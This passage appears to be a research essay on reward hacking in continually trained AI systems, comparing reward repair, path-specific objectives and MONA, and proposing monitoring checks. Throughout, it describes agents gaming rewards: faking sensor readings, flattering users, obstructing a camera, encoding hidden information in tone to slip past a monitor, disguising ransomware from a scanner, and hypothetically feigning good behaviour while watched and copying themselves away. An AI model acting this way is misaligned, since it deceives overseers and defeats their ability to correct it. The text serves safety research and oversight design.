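If $d$ is 0.1%, $r$ is 1% and a fault costs a fifth of a day's revenue, the best interval is two days. The best interval rises to 20 days if a fault costs 20 days' revenue, perhaps because customers leave for good. Better testing lowers $r$, which makes frequent updates safer. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy, which would lower $F$.

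Oralytics updated its policy every week without anyone approving the change. Its designers could allow this because the agent could only send a prompt or not, and they had limited how often it could choose each option, so they knew before the trial began roughly the worst it could do. No one can predict the worst outcome in this way for a coding agent that can run any command.

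## Correcting the reward and removing the incentive

When engineers can't restrict an agent to harmless actions, its behavior depends more on its reward. They can repair the reward each time they find a fault, or they can design the objective so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the people, prices or records that determine its score. Companies that train on live outcomes have mostly repaired the reward, and the evidence for removing the incentive comes from simulations.

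### Repairing the reward as faults appear

Cursor's engineers repaired Composer's reward twice, once to address broken tool calls and once to address needless questions. Such repairs don't always work, and Meta had trouble correcting its model for predicting heart reactions, which gave low scores to some answers that rightly refused a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the training examples behind this bias, but it hardly shrank, so they left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to outweigh their effect.

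Silver and Sutton propose making repair part of the learning process. A neural network would compute the agent's reward from signals in the world, and feedback from users would keep adjusting that network. In a simple version with signals $g_1,\dots,g_k$, such as steps walked and hours slept, the reward is

$$R_w=w_1g_1+\dots+w_kg_k$$

The agent learns to raise $R_w$, while a slower outer process changes the weights $w$ to raise users' satisfaction. A small amount of feedback could then steer a large amount of learning. For example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to people revising a target when they see others gaming it, and concede that the method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

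Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail. He imagines a fitness agent that attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Whether new weights would fix this depends on which measurements the agent can fake. To use invented numbers, suppose honest coaching raises both recorded steps and recorded sleep by 2 points, while the shaker raises steps by 10 and leaves sleep unchanged. With a weight of $w$ on steps and $1-w$ on sleep, coaching earns 2 and the shaker earns $10w$, so coaching earns more once users' complaints have pushed $w$ below 0.2. But if the agent also learns to fake 10 points of sleep, cheating earns 10 and coaching earns 2 whatever the weights are.

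Byrnes thinks a sufficiently powerful agent would always be in the second situation. Every available combination of signals would reward some dangerous behaviour, so a clever method of choosing among them would not help.

The agent could also game the feedback that is supposed to correct the reward, by pressuring people to approve or by changing them so that they show less distress. User feedback has already contributed to milder versions of this problem. Simulated therapy clients gave high ratings to encouragement that harmed them, and the thumbs-ups that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward probably favoured flattery.

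### When trial and error stops working

Byrnes's other main objection concerns what he calls the usual debugging loop. Engineers train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works well today and will for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the engineers' intervention as one more obstacle. Such an agent could behave well while people were watching and copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach, so correcting it afterwards would be too late.

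*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out four conditions for correcting a faulty reward. People must be able to tell that the behaviour is bad, fix the reward without breaking the agent, replace the version in use, and do all this before serious harm occurs. Cursor appears to have met these conditions in both of its published cases. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but only after releasing it to every user. If nobody notices a security hole for three months, the first condition isn't met, even if the agent isn't hiding anything.

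Correcting the reward can also make a fault harder to detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for profit and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If engineers then penalize the agent in training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

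Byrnes is writing about future agents that would get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get much of theirs from imitating human text, and he regards their apparent kindness as some evidence that the kindness is real. In the comments on his post, he predicted that companies would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a less optimistic assessment. It attributes current models' misbehaviour mainly to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and reports that the known remedies have not solved the problem. It does not describe the misbehaviour as deliberate sabotage, so efforts to correct models may be falling behind well before agents start to resist correction.

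### Whether companies must solve reward hacking anyway

One reader replied to Byrnes that companies may be unable to build very capable agents until they have solved reward hacking. AlphaZero could train itself far beyond human level because the rules of chess left it no way to cheat. An agent trained to do research under a flawed reward might learn to write papers that look good and software that doesn't work. If each repair led to a new trick, progress would stall until somebody found a general solution. That solution could also help with safety.

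Byrnes answered that even without a general solution, an owner can reward success by waiting until the success is beyond doubt. Suppose the owner gives an agent $100,000 and rewards it only after withdrawing $1 billion and spending a year checking for crimes and other tricks. This could produce a very profitable agent that would still seize control of the reward as soon as it could. Byrnes added that the method would not work for AI safety research, because experts there can't reliably distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one. The reader replied that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it, and gave this as the main reason for disagreeing.

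Waiting a year is hard to combine with current live training, because at one release every five hours, Cursor would replace its model about 1,750 times in that time. Byrnes assumes a future agent that can learn from very few rewards.

The reader's argument is most convincing for faults that make a product worse. Broken tool calls left Composer's users without help, so Cursor had a commercial reason to fix them. The argument is less convincing for faults that raise the numbers a company cares about, such as the flattery that brought people back to ChatGPT. A company could build a very capable chatbot without removing the flattery.

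### Cutting one path to the reward

The alternative to repair starts from the question of how an agent's actions reach its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, answer it with a drawing in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For a recommender, part of the drawing looks like this:

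```
                 ┌────────► whether the user returns ───┐
recommendation ──┤                                      ├──► later clicks
                 └───x────► what the user likes ────────┘
```

Both chains can increase the recommender's reward. Most people would accept a recommender that brings users back by serving them well, but not one that changes their tastes to make them easier to please. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes computing the reward as if the arrow marked x were removed.

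Let $S$ stand for whether the user returns and $Z$ for what the user likes. Let $a$ be the recommendation under consideration and $\bar a$ a default one. The ordinary and path-specific objectives are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_a,Z_a)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

The subscripts show which recommendation produced each quantity. The path-specific objective gives the agent credit for users who return, but it calculates their clicks from the tastes they would have had under the default. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender gave up about 2.4 clicks to make users more partisan and later gained about 5.3 from the change, but a path-specific objective would count only the loss.

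Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the idea with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get the 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

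If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way, so it can respond to a change without having an incentive to cause it. The researchers also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. They subtracted 11 for each push, a penalty that neither agent had seen in training. The path-specific agent averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent scored −1.

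They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where the outer loop copies the most accurate recommenders. They changed only how that loop scored the recommenders, using one of three estimates of users' tastes: their initial tastes, a forecast of how tastes normally develop, or the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. All three reduced the drift in tastes over 100 runs, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Rotating recommenders between copies of the site reduced the drift at first but increased it later.

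Tastes kept drifting because in this simulation people come to like whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive makes an agent indifferent to a change, so it is safe only where accidental changes are mostly harmless. It would not protect someone whose favourite articles happened to be the most radicalising, since the recommender would choose them because the person already liked them.

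### What the designer has to know

A path-specific objective needs a correct diagram. If engineers overlook a route by which recommendations affect tastes, the agent still has an incentive to use it. Engineers also have to decide which influences are improper and measure tastes or beliefs well enough to hold them constant in the calculation. Choosing a default raises the same ethical problem as choosing between people's earlier and later preferences.

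Experiments alone usually can't measure the missing quantity when effects occur over several steps. A company can show someone an article or withhold it, but it can't observe a person who has read the article but has the later tastes of someone who hasn't. Engineers can calculate the quantity in a simulator, or estimate it by making further assumptions about how people change.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt mention that an agent should perhaps have no incentive to control market prices, since deliberately moving them may be illegal. One way to apply their method would be to value each trade at the price that would have held without the agent's earlier orders. In the earlier example of six small purchases and two large sales, this would turn the profit of 0.38 into a loss of 1.20. But the agent would also ignore the real cost of pushing up the price of its own later purchases, so it might trade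 too much.

### Approving actions before the results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a diagram of every influence. They call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. An ordinary agent learns from the rewards that follow an action, often many steps later. A MONA agent learns only from the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether the action will be useful later. With $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$, $\gamma$ for the weight on later rewards and $A_i$ for the approval, the two objectives are

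$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2r_{i+2}+\dots\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i+A_i$$

The overseer considers an action's likely later effects when deciding whether to approve it, but training does not reward the agent for what happens later. A coding agent could still learn to prepare a database before changing it, because a reviewer can see why that is useful. It would have no incentive to prepare the user to accept bad work later, unless the reviewer approved of that too.

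The researchers tested this in three closed environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

One problem in the collection asks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If the answer is yes for all ten test triangles, a program that always answers yes passes every test. Suppose the model's genuine attempt at a solution would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests. The model then earns a total reward of $0.1+0.6=0.7$ with thorough tests and $0.1+1=1.1$ with trivial ones. Ordinary training passes the later reward back to the test-writing step, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, that step earns 0.1 with either set of tests.

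Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on tests the models never saw. The researchers had to tell the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. This makes the result less natural, though both methods started from the same instruction.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had encoded nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's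 ratio of debt to income as very low, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income.

When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not, with five runs per method. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still used the hidden code. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but not that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide it.

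The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game after one block, but an agent that first obstructed the camera's view could score twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one block. Adding errors to the overseer's judgement made the MONA agent less reliable at the task. Letting it look a few steps further ahead could restore its performance without leading it to obstruct the camera, but it did obstruct the camera when it looked too far ahead.

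### Approval that depends on outcomes

The overseer's judgement must not depend on the actual outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and based approval on the result. The agent again learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone, this time to the copy.

Better forecasts can also reintroduce the problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will score. Traders who spotted the hidden code would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

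This restriction conflicts with Silver and Sutton's case for live rewards, since MONA rules out strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. For example, an overseer would probably have rejected a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant.

MONA does not necessarily limit the agent to the overseer's own skill. If approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert on average, because it picks the best action at every step. But it can miss plans that pay off only through several steps the expert would not take. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting for this reason. He thinks highly capable agents will probably need long-term goals, though he regards such goals as dangerous. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues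 do not recommend MONA for most current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that earns reward in a single step, such as flattering the overseer. Meta's training already rewarded each message only for the heart it was predicted to receive, and the chatbot still learned to add farewells. The simulated therapy chatbot learned harmful encouragement in conversations of one or two answers. MONA would be more useful against manipulation that needs preparation, such as buying shares to raise the price before selling them.

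### What caught the live failures

None of the live systems described so far used a path-specific objective or MONA, so the people running them relied on noticing faults. The table covers the main live cases, including two, the petrol margins and the blank schedules, that were not clearly caused by an agent learning to exploit its reward.

| Failure | What raised the alarm | What had missed it |
|---|---|---|
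| Composer made broken tool calls | Not published | The training data, which left those calls out |
| Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits | Monitoring of the editing rate | The reward, which did not penalise unwritten code |
| Meta's chatbot added needless farewells | Staff reading the answers | The count of hearts, which rose |
| GPT-4o flattered users | Users' reactions and monitoring after release | Offline tests and an A/B test |
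| Twitter's ranking favoured political tweets that users did not want | Outside researchers who surveyed users | A/B tests of time spent |
| Petrol margins rose where every local station used pricing software | Economists who studied public price records | The stations' own margins, which looked better |
| Oralytics participants received blank schedules | Clinic staff who looked at a dashboard | Probably any check on the algorithm alone, since it was working |

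In every published case, people noticed the problem by reading the answers, asking users a different question or tracking a quantity that the model wasn't trained to increase, rather than by looking at the rewarded measure itself. The table can't show how often such checks succeed, because it omits failures that nobody noticed.

### Which checks to put first

Reading a sample of answers takes little effort and would catch common faults. In 200 messages from the version of Meta's model that gave hearts the most weight, a reader would find about six containing "bye", compared with one or two from the baseline, and would notice the warmer tone in many more. But a fault that affected one message in 5,000 would have only a 4% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

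A company that updates its model often should keep a small group of users on an old version, so that whoever reads the new model's answers has something to compare them with. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 80% of requests, and each release lowers that rate by half a percent of its value. For the change after one release to be twice the random error, engineers would need about 80,000 requests per version. After ten releases, or roughly two days, a comparison with the original version would need only about 900 per version. The same users should stay in the group for months, so that slow changes in their habits have time to appear. But the old version can have faults too. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so a comparison with it would have made the April update look less harmful than it was.

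Results for vulnerable users should come next, at least for chatbots that people confide in. If 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement, and an update raises the rate of harmful answers to them from 2% to 6%, the average over all users rises only from 2% to 2.08%. In a test of 100,000 answers per version, that difference could easily be chance, but the 2,000 answers to susceptible users would show the change clearly. Engineers have to define such groups in advance, because a search through hundreds of groups would turn up some alarming differences by chance.

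Outcomes that take weeks or months to appear come too late to stop a bad release, but they can reveal harm that users don't notice at the time. A company could inspect a sample of accepted code for security holes after three months, or ask people weeks later whether they regret following a chatbot's advice. It should keep at least one of these measures out of the reward and not use it to choose between versions. Otherwise training will select for good results on that measure too, and the measure will no longer be an independent check.

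These checks matter only if somebody can act on them when the main numbers look good. After releasing GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. That is practical for a few large updates a year, but Cursor's fastest pace would mean about 34 releases a week, too many for anyone to examine closely. A reviewer there could instead have the power to halt all releases and return users to the last version that people had examined.
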